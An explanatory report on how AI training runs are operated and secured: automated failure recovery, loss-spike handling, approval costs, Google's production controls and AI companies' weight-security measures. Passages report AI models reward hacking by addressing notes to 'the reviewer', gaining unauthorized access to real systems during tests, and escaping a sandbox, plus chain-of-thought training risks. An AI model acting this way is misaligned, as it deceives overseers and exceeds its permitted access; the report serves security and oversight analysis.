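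Most of the failed series had software or network problems that no restart could fix. One job failed 30 times in a row. In another case, someone had replaced hardware without renewing its GPU licenses, so the job could not get enough machines and retries failed for hours. Engineers also manually kept suspect servers out of the main job by keeping them busy with small jobs.

Automation can do more if an earlier version of the code still works. ByteRobust undoes recent code changes when a restart fails, and the team responsible looks for the bug while training continues. ByteDance gives figures for two production runs on 9,600 GPUs, one of a conventional ("dense") model and one of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each piece of text:

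| How ByteRobust resolved the incident | Dense model, about three months | Mixture-of-experts model, about one month |
|---|---|---|
| Removed machines after a clear fault | 128 | 71 |
| Removed machines after a hang or slowdown | 15 | 9 |
| Returned to earlier code | 12 | 14 |
| Installed a change that engineers had requested | 20 | 31 |
| Total | 175 | 125 |

The requested changes matter most for the question of human access. In the second run, engineers made one in four of the interventions to change code or data. ByteDance deliberately starts with a simple version of the training software and improves it during the run. By the end, the two runs used their GPUs 1.25 and 1.58 times as efficiently as at the start.

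ByteRobust can install these changes without rebuilding the environment on each machine. In tests, this took 46 to 65 seconds, compared with 454 to 768 seconds for requeuing the whole job. Urgent fixes stop the run at once. Other changes wait for the next failure, which will probably come soon, or for a deadline, normally 24 hours away. A database records every change so that engineers can trace and reproduce it.

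Reflection organizes its runs even more like production software. It treats the start of a run as a release, with one person in charge, and freezes the code and software package in advance. The team tests the final settings on a smaller cluster before using the full one. During the run, two people are always on call, and they record every failure and restart in a shared logbook.

Even so, engineers changed the code during the run. Login credentials for the software expired and crashed the job. Engineers had already written a fix, but it had missed the release cutoff, so they added it mid-run. They later installed a larger set of fixes in a planned restart before the last 20% of the steps. The share of time that produced useful training rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. A strict ban on changes would have protected the run from new bugs but kept it inefficient to the end.

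Reflection gives separate figures for a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Most of the GPUs in this stage generate attempts, and the system can replace many of them without restarting the part that updates the weights. Of 99 recorded failures, automation resolved 89, and people restored service in two cases after automatic recovery failed. Automatic recovery was interrupted in seven others, and the record of the last case doesn't show who or what fixed it.

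### Changing the experiment

A run can also train a poor model even when the software works correctly. The loss may jump suddenly, which researchers call a spike, or climb and never recover. Researchers then have to decide whether to wait, go back to an earlier checkpoint or change the training method.

When problems arose in the OPT run, Meta's engineers usually went back to an earlier checkpoint and reduced the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Early on, they also lowered the limit on the size of the gradient. They tried a simpler method of updating the weights, but switched back when progress stalled. They also installed a newer version of the training software partway through. Zhang and colleagues chose restart points by looking for signs that the run was still healthy there, a judgment that would be hard to turn into a fixed rule in advance.

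Researchers don't agree on a standard remedy for loss spikes. *COPUS* (2026) reports that the team that trained Google's PaLM model handled roughly 20 spikes by going back about 100 steps and skipping the batch of data that had triggered the spike. But in the experiments in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), skipping such batches only delayed the next spike. The researchers suspect that the instability was already in the weights and optimizer state, and that the data merely exposed it. A system that automatically skipped bad batches might therefore leave the underlying instability in place and let the run deteriorate.

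The Llama 3 run had few spikes, and Meta never had to correct a diverging loss. Its researchers still changed the training data several times. They added more non-English text, mathematics and recent web pages, and reduced the share of data that turned out to be poor. Meta counts operators' changes to settings or data among 47 planned interruptions, separately from the 419 unexpected ones. The well-known figure of three manual interventions is therefore a poor guide to how often people changed the experiment.

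*K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers six models trained at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, separates the work of software and people more clearly. It distinguishes automatic restarts from interventions, defined as deliberate human changes to settings, data or code. Every 30 minutes, a program checks the largest model's recent loss. If the loss stays above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeds 1.2 at least once, the program restarts the run from the last checkpoint before the loss rose.

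Restarting from an earlier step works for a passing disturbance but can also create a loop. In one run, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The run restarted from step 199,500 and usually hit another spike at nearly the same place. It got past that point after going back to step 196,000, but soon had trouble again. It then restarted more than 40 times from step 200,500 and moved on only after going back to step 200,000.

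The team deliberately kept this loop, in which repeated failures alert an engineer, who decides how far to roll back the run. During this model's main training, the run went back past the latest checkpoint 40 times, once by 4,217 steps. The automated rule's thresholds are also based on one model's loss, so people have to choose new ones if the normal range changes.

Such decisions can use a lot of computing time. In the Gemini 2.5 run, the chips spent 93.4% of the time computing, and Google attributes the other 6.6% to reorganizing after failures and to rare cases in which that did not work. But about 4.5% of the computed steps were repeats or rollbacks while people investigated problems with the model. If every step takes equally long, these used

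0.934 × 0.045 ≈ 0.042, or about 4.2% of the run.

Google therefore lost nearly two-thirds as much time to investigating the model as to all the interruptions combined.

### AI systems that watch training

Recent experiments test whether software can take over more of this judgment. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) compares language models and simpler statistical tools as monitors for 300 training runs, 100 of which failed. Excluding a simple threshold on a measurement that the researchers had also used to define many of the failures, the best monitor caught 41% of the failures and wrongly stopped 17% of the healthy runs. At those rates, it would stop 41 failing runs and 34 healthy ones across all 300. Such a monitor could usefully alert an engineer, but few companies would let it end an expensive run by itself.

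In *AI Training Manager*, Rao and Advani (2026) let a language model change the training method during a run. The model reads measurements from the run and chooses from a limited set of actions, and ordinary software checks each choice before it takes effect. This is much like the narrow APIs Google built for its engineers. In a test on a small language model that they had set up to fail, the manager's changes reduced the final error on held-out text by 54.3%. In a simulated robot task, the manager raised the rate of safe success from 41% to 71% under one set of bad settings and from 12% to 76% under another.

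The failures chosen for the experiments were easy to interpret, and a mistake on a small model wastes little computing time. A spike late in a large run can have several plausible causes, and testing the wrong remedy may waste hours on thousands of GPUs. The results show that the control mechanism works, but they are weak evidence that a language model would make good decisions on a large run.

Small experiments may suit AI agents better. In *AlphaLab* (2026), agents design and run series of experiments that last about 40 hours and cost $150 to $200 in language model fees. If more than 40% of recent experiments fail, a supervising agent reads the error logs and rewrites the guidance that the other agents use. It saves the new text in version control, where people can see and undo the change. Version control doesn't prevent bad changes, but an error in one batch of cheap experiments does limited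 harm.

### What the published figures leave out

Companies mostly publish accounts of flagship runs that produced a model they were willing to release. They are unlikely to write a technical report about a run they abandoned after weeks of manual repairs, so the published figures probably make automation look better than it is on a typical run.

The measures also differ. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), for instance, describes fully automated fault detection and recovery, with "98.48% availability" across tens of thousands of accelerators. A high figure may reflect a generous definition as much as a reliable system:

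| Run | Reported figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | More than 90% | Time spent on useful training |
| Wan and colleagues, 9,600 GPUs | Up to 97% | Productive training time |
| *Gemini 2.5* | 93.4% | Time spent computing, including steps that Google later repeated |
| *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* | 98.48% | Availability |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, main training | 77.0% | Time spent on steps that contributed to the final model |

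Reflection's figure looks the worst partly because it excludes discarded steps and counts 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for other purposes. Google's more recent account, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), gives the share of "effective" progress for Gemini 2.5 as 93%. This appears to be the same 93.4% figure, rounded. If so, it doesn't subtract the steps that people repeated while investigating the model.

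These accounts barely cover small experiments, although those make up most of the work. ByteDance ran 778,135 language-model training jobs in three months, or roughly 8,500 a day. It counted about 55,000 incidents on them, 17.3% of which were deliberate restarts to change code or data, but it describes only a few of the largest jobs in detail. Researchers might change a small experiment by editing a file and starting again, which might not count as an incident.

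The recovery figures don't show who can access the machines. A hundred researchers could have permanent shell access to servers that are replaced automatically when they break, and a run that needs a person every day could still route every change through a safe proxy. Reflection has two people on call, but more may be able to log in. An outsider would need counts of accounts, sessions and manual commands to judge human access, and companies don't usually include these in reports on their models.

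### Which changes already fit an automated path

Of the changes people make during a training run, hardware recovery best fits the automated route under Zero Touch Prod. Engineers can decide in advance what counts as a broken machine, and software can remove it, bring in a spare and restart from a checkpoint. Silent data corruption is the main exception, because finding the faulty machine may still take days of investigation.

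Software repair only partly fits Zero Touch Prod. Automation can return to earlier code or install a new version once engineers have written one. ByteRobust's database also records each change, although a record alone doesn't mean that a colleague approved it. Engineers still have to find unfamiliar bugs, and they may need broad access to the running job to do so. A gradual rollout is also difficult when all the machines have to work on the same step.

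Research changes fit no-human-access operation least well because choosing them is harder than applying them. A researcher could request a new learning rate or data mix through a tool that checks the values, records the reason and restarts the run from a chosen checkpoint. The tool could reject a learning rate ten times higher than any the team had tested, but the researcher would still have to judge whether halving the rate would produce a better model.

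## Whether production rules suit experimental training

Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), one of Google's strictest production controls, allows a job to run only if a colleague has reviewed its program and settings. Google engineers Czapiński and Wolafka (2023) wrote in *Workload Security Rings* that BAB works well for mature products but greatly slows early development and experiments. Their example was "fine-tuning ML model parameters", which could mean adjusting a trained model's weights or trying different training settings. They concluded that some jobs will always run without BAB.

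Google repeated the point more cautiously in its 2024 document on production services, writing that BAB "might" slow early development and experiments with no sensitive data. It also replaced the machine learning example with one about encoding public data. The newer wording doesn't cover experiments that use or produce valuable weights.

### Separate machines for unreviewed code

Borg normally runs many jobs on each machine. A job that exploits a flaw in the operating system could take over the machine and attack its neighbors, so Google keeps unreviewed jobs away from important ones. Google sorts jobs into four classes, which it calls workload security rings, and divides its machines into three types of pool:

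| Ring | What belongs in it | Where it may run |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | Jobs critical to Google's security, such as identity management | Foundational machines only |
| Sensitive | Jobs that could cause widespread outages or can reach user or customer data | Production machines only |
| Hardened | Less critical jobs that use BAB or run in a sandbox | Preferably production machines, otherwise development machines |
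| Unhardened | Everything else, including untrusted code | Development machines only |

A sandbox is an environment that limits what a program can do to the machine it runs on. Some jobs need one even if they use BAB. For example, a malicious video could still exploit a bug in a video encoder that has passed review.

Separate pools waste capacity. Suppose two groups of jobs each need up to 600 machines, but they peak at different times and never need more than 1,000 together. One shared pool needs 1,000 machines, while two separate pools need 1,200. Hardened jobs reduce the waste because they can run in whichever pool has room. In return, they may not start new jobs, so an intruder who takes over a hardened job on a development machine can't use it to launch a program on a production machine.

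Google also has to move machines between pools as demand changes. For each move, it empties the machine, reboots it and runs its most thorough check of the firmware. Czapiński and Wolafka found that a weekly schedule works well because it smooths out the differences between day and night and between weekdays and weekends. If demand jumps suddenly, engineers may temporarily lift the restrictions to prevent an outage, at some risk to security. Google says sandboxes can also reduce efficiency by a double-digit percentage, depending on the job and the sandbox.

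Google doesn't say where it trains its most capable models. Their weights are valuable enough that training them would seem to be a sensitive job, and Czapiński and Wolafka write that sensitive jobs must use BAB. A run whose code changes too quickly for BAB would count as unhardened and share a pool with untrusted code. Google may avoid this problem by giving training its own machines, since it already operates several separate pools for its more important jobs. A run that fills its machines also doesn't share them with other jobs, although it may still share a network and storage.

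### How a training run differs from a service

Many of the production rules assume that a service has spare copies and an older version that still works. A large training run differs on both points and several others:

| | Typical production service | Large training run |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | Many, so others can take over if one fails | One job spread across all its machines |
| First test of a change | On a few of the live copies | On a separate, smaller run |
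| Undoing a change | Go back to the previous version | Go back to a checkpoint and repeat the lost work |
| Code changes | Mostly routine releases | Occasional in the main run, constant in small experiments |
| Cost of waiting for approval | Usually low, because the old version keeps serving users | High if the run has stopped, otherwise usually low |
| What most needs protecting | Customers' data and the service itself | Model weights and training methods |

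Engineers can copy a checkpoint to a smaller cluster and test a change on it for a few hundred steps. This should catch a crash or a mistyped setting, but it may miss a fault that appears only across thousands of machines or after several days. It therefore protects a training run less than a gradual rollout protects a service.

Rollback, however, is more complete for a training run than for many services. A service that has deleted a customer's file can't get it back by reinstalling old code, but a checkpoint restores the whole run to an earlier state, though all the computing done since then is lost. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model because it saw signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns high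 scores without doing the task properly. The model had started to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that never mentioned one. Anthropic changed the training tasks and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the behavior appeared.

Model weights are harder to isolate than many kinds of customer data because the training program has to read and rewrite them at every step. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* explains that researchers can train a model only if its weights are on research infrastructure. Attackers can therefore target that infrastructure and the credentials that give access to it.

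However, people rarely need to copy the weights to change the run. A researcher can lower the learning rate through a tool that has no command for downloading a checkpoint. Anthropic included research tools without direct access to weights in the security plans it published in October 2024. Some investigations do require examining the weights themselves, such as finding damage like the 32 corrupted weights in Meta's two-trillion-weight model, but a tool could make the comparison and return only the weights that differ.

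Zero Touch Prod uses one set of controls against both accidents and malicious insiders. A company that trains models can partly separate the two problems by making the weights very hard to copy while still letting researchers change the experiment quickly.

### What waiting for approval costs

A hypothetical run shows how expensive approval by a second person might be. Suppose the run uses 10,000 accelerators for 60 days. Twice a day it stops for a change, and all the accelerators sit idle for 15 minutes until a colleague approves. Each wait loses

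10,000 × 0.25 hours = 2,500 accelerator-hours.

The 120 waits lose 300,000 accelerator-hours. The whole run has 10,000 × 24 × 60 = 14.4 million, so the share lost is

300,000 ÷ 14,400,000 ≈ 0.02, or about 2%.

The loss depends mostly on how quickly someone approves the request. If approval takes one minute, as Beekley estimated for Google's security and privacy group, the loss falls to about 0.14%. A single request that arrives at night and waits eight hours wastes 80,000 accelerator-hours, as much as 32 waits of 15 minutes. A company that requires approval for urgent changes to a large run therefore needs an approver on call as well as an engineer.

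Two waits a day is also a fairly high assumption. ByteDance's engineers requested about one change a day on the busier of its two large runs, and a colleague can review most changes while the accelerators keep running. ByteDance already holds non-urgent changes until the next failure or a deadline, so a colleague could approve them during that time without idling any accelerators.

A mistake can lose much more time than approval takes. The 120 waits add up to 30 hours, while a rollback like Anthropic's loses 72. Approval would save time overall if it prevented one such rollback in every two runs. It might not have prevented Anthropic's, though. The model had learned to write to a reviewer on tasks that included one, and then did the same on other tasks. A colleague who read the tasks beforehand could easily have failed to predict this. Better monitoring during the run might save more time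 than requiring a second person's approval.

Requiring a colleague's approval is much less practical for small experiments. ByteDance ran roughly 8,500 language-model training jobs a day. If each needed one minute of a colleague's attention, approvals would take about 142 hours a day, the full-time work of nearly 18 people. Reviewers would soon approve requests without reading them. Small experiments instead need automatic checks and limits on what each job can access.

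### The case for stricter rules

The simplest argument for production-style controls is that the weights are valuable. Someone who steals them can run the model on other computers, without the company's monitoring or safeguards. A stolen production credential may expose one service's data, but a thief with a full copy of the weights has the main result of a very expensive training run, and the company can't undo that by changing a password.

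Large runs also resemble production more than the word "experimental" suggests. Reflection froze its code before the run started and put one person in charge, as a company might for an important release. Software now handles most hardware failures on the best-documented large runs, so engineers have less reason to log in to individual machines.

Anthropic's experience in the spring of 2026 shows that fast, loosely controlled changes can also damage the model. Reinforcement learning uses "environments", which combine a task with a way to score the model's attempts. According to Anthropic, its teams were producing environments faster than its systems could check them. It also found that several misconfigurations had caused some runs to train on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real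 reasoning.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the software behind them. Environments now have to meet an agreed specification, and each repaired one had to pass a new review before it could be used in another run. Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using, including broken tasks and opportunities for reward hacking.

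This is close to what BAB does for production code, although Anthropic checked whether the environments worked, not only who had approved them. Human approval had a familiar weakness, because reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training too long.

### What research needs that production doesn't

The best objection to strict rules is that nobody can list in advance everything a researcher will need to do. An engineer running a service usually wants to return it to a known healthy state, while a researcher may want to try something that hasn't been done in any previous run. For example, a safety check can reject a learning rate outside the tested range, but the purpose of the experiment may be to test a new range.

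Unfamiliar faults create a similar problem. An engineer might need to attach a debugger to a running program, compare intermediate results from several machines and change the code that records them. A narrow API would not support this work. Google's proxy for arbitrary commands would allow more, but the approver would need to understand both the command and the training method.

Delays also add up across a research program, even when no accelerator stands idle. If a researcher can test four ideas a day without the controls and three with them, that researcher runs a quarter fewer experiments. This may matter more than the 2% in the example above, but the effect is hard to estimate without measuring it.

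Anthropic has started to test how much extreme security, including isolated networks and limited remote connections, would slow its main work. Its *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety targets, describes a plan for a very small "mock secure research environment" for this purpose. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within the next one or two years. By October, it had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to test how much the restrictions reduced productivity. It had put little effort into the matching physical security, and it published no figure for the slowdown.

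Anthropic plans to move some inference (running finished models) into isolated environments in the near future. It has not announced a similar timeline for training. This order makes sense because people need to change the machines that run finished models much less often than those used for training.

These objections apply mainly to rules that require people to ask permission before changing an experiment. They apply much less to recording who made each change, blocking unnecessary network connections or making the weights difficult to copy, because none of these controls requires anyone to know in advance which learning rate will work.

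### Strict rules only for the largest runs

A company could apply strict rules to its flagship runs and looser ones to small experiments that don't use valuable weights. Google's rings similarly let unreviewed code run if it stays on development machines. This would avoid most of the 142 hours of daily approvals in the ByteDance example and still protect the most expensive runs.

A job's size is a poor guide to its risk. Fine-tuning can take a small fraction of the computing time of the original training, yet it may start from a complete copy of the company's best model. If every small job has looser rules, an intruder would attack one of those. The rules should depend on what a job can read and change. Even a short experiment needs strict rules if it uses frontier weights, but loose rules are reasonable for a small model trained from scratch on public data.

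Like weights, training methods can be secrets. In its October 2024 plans, Anthropic listed training techniques and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) among the sensitive information it would restrict by role. Even a small experiment may contain a new method that would save a competitor months of work. A company might still give its own researchers loose rules for such an experiment, but it should keep outsiders away from the code and results.

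Researchers also develop methods in small experiments and then add the useful ones to the main run, so code that nobody reviewed at first can end up handling the most valuable weights. The company needs a separate review before code moves into the main run. Anthropic's problem with environments arose at this step, when new ones were entering production training faster than the company could vet them.

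Another danger comes from the models themselves, because many reinforcement learning tasks run code that a model wrote and no person has reviewed. Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their usual safeguards, in an outside company's test environment that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Anthropic acknowledged that its months of work to strengthen internal security had not covered evaluations, especially those run by other organizations.

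The incidents involved tests rather than training, but they show how a company can protect its main systems while neglecting a less formal activity that uses the same models. A job with few secrets may still need a strong sandbox if it runs a capable model, and even a strong sandbox may fail. According to Anthropic, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed sandbox through an unknown vulnerability.

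OpenAI has since tightened its rules for such jobs. SecurityWeek reports that anything in OpenAI's research infrastructure that runs untrusted or model-written code must now use a stronger sandbox. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* adds that OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards.

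A two-week pause is more than ten times as long as the 30 hours of waiting in the earlier example, so OpenAI evidently considered some security work worth a large delay. But OpenAI was responding to an unusual danger, and the pause doesn't show that researchers could tolerate an approval request for every experiment.

Stronger sandboxes also use accelerator time throughout a run. One that slowed the hypothetical 60-day run by 10% would use 1.44 million accelerator-hours, nearly five times as many as the approvals. The loss might be smaller if the company sandboxed only the model-written code and left the main training program outside.

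### What AI companies say about human access

Anthropic has published the most detail about who can reach its weights. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the controls the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person. The access expires automatically. This is very similar to Google's access on demand.

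Anthropic also requires cryptographic signatures on changes to repositories that contain model weights or security infrastructure, makes particular teams responsible for critical parts of the code and requires extra reviews for some changes. Claude helps review routine changes, especially minor edits to code that a person has already approved. This could make peer review more practical for fast-changing research code, although Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude misses a harmful change.

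Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* says that many of its more than 100 controls follow established practice, but it describes one as more unusual, a limit on how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights took up two terabytes, for example, an intruder with a connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy them in about 27 minutes. At 100 megabits a second, copying them would take about 44 hours, which would give the company much more time to notice. Anthropic hasn't published its actual limit. The control suits research well because it doesn't restrict what people do inside the cluster, but it can't stop someone from sabotaging a run.

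Anthropic has since added to these measures, and said in its February 2026 risk report that people with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Its systems also reject sensitive operations from outside approved networks, even with valid credentials. From April, Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and it set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers left model training to help.

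"Reduced" implies that some standing access remained, and Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts had it before or after. In 2024, Anthropic had planned to remove persistent, high-privilege access to weights altogether. The two statements may describe different kinds of access, since a person can have an account on a system that holds weights without permission to copy them.

Anthropic's standard also excludes "sophisticated insiders", the people whom ZTP most directly restricts. Anthropic defines them as those who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Until May 2025, the company explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Two-person approval still makes theft harder for a dishonest researcher, but Anthropic doesn't claim that its controls would stop one.

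OpenAI described similar rules for weights in 2024 in *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, which presents AccessManager, a service that sends each access request to the right approvers. Access to research storage that holds weights required approval from more than one person and expired after a set time. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reports that infrastructure changes also needed approval from several people, but that OpenAI kept its approach flexible so that researchers could work quickly. This is an early version of the compromise between protecting weights and leaving experiments relatively free. More recently, OpenAI made a much less specific commitment in a document on its program for national governments, promising continuous oversight of everyone with access to its models.

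In a 2024 report, the research institute RAND defined five security levels for model weights, based on the attackers each should withstand. Level 4 should stop most operations by the most capable state hackers, and level 5 should stop even the operations those states treat as top priorities. RAND also advised companies to keep weights on a few closely monitored systems and authorize fewer people to access them. Google DeepMind used RAND's levels in the 2025 version of its safety framework to recommend protection against theft for models with certain dangerous capabilities. The framework also covers misuse and deceptive model behavior, but its security levels concern weight theft and don't settle how researchers should change a training run.

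Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends roughly level 4 for the whole industry once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. It also recommends, for that point, controls strong enough to restrain malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. This would go well beyond the protections Anthropic introduced in 2025. But Anthropic says it can't commit to the recommendations alone, because a company that paused to meet them could fall behind less careful competitors.

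Anthropic's plan relies more on monitoring people than on removing their access. By January 2027, it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by employees or AI systems. Monitoring suits unpredictable research better than a fixed list of commands, but it can detect a problem too late, as Google found when it monitored SSH sessions.

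### How much outsiders can verify

Most of these statements are the companies' own descriptions of their controls. Anthropic has several outside security certifications, some of which required audits. It says outside auditors suggested important improvements to the design of its 2025 protections, and it acknowledged at the time that it still had exceptions and bypasses to resolve. Maginative reports that OpenAI uses internal and external teams to simulate attacks. Such checks can find weaknesses, but the public can't learn from a certificate how many researchers can open a shell during a training run or how often they do.

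Anthropic's security standard doesn't cover threats from certain insiders. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that "insiders" can't reasonably include staff at Amazon or Google, which host Anthropic's models. If that is right, Anthropic has to protect its weights from people at those companies who might be able to reach them.

Machines with no operator login, such as those AWS describes, would remove one route for such a person, but they would not protect against everyone who can enter a data center or approve new software. A laboratory that rents its computers depends on its cloud provider's access rules as well as its own, so outsiders would need evidence about both.
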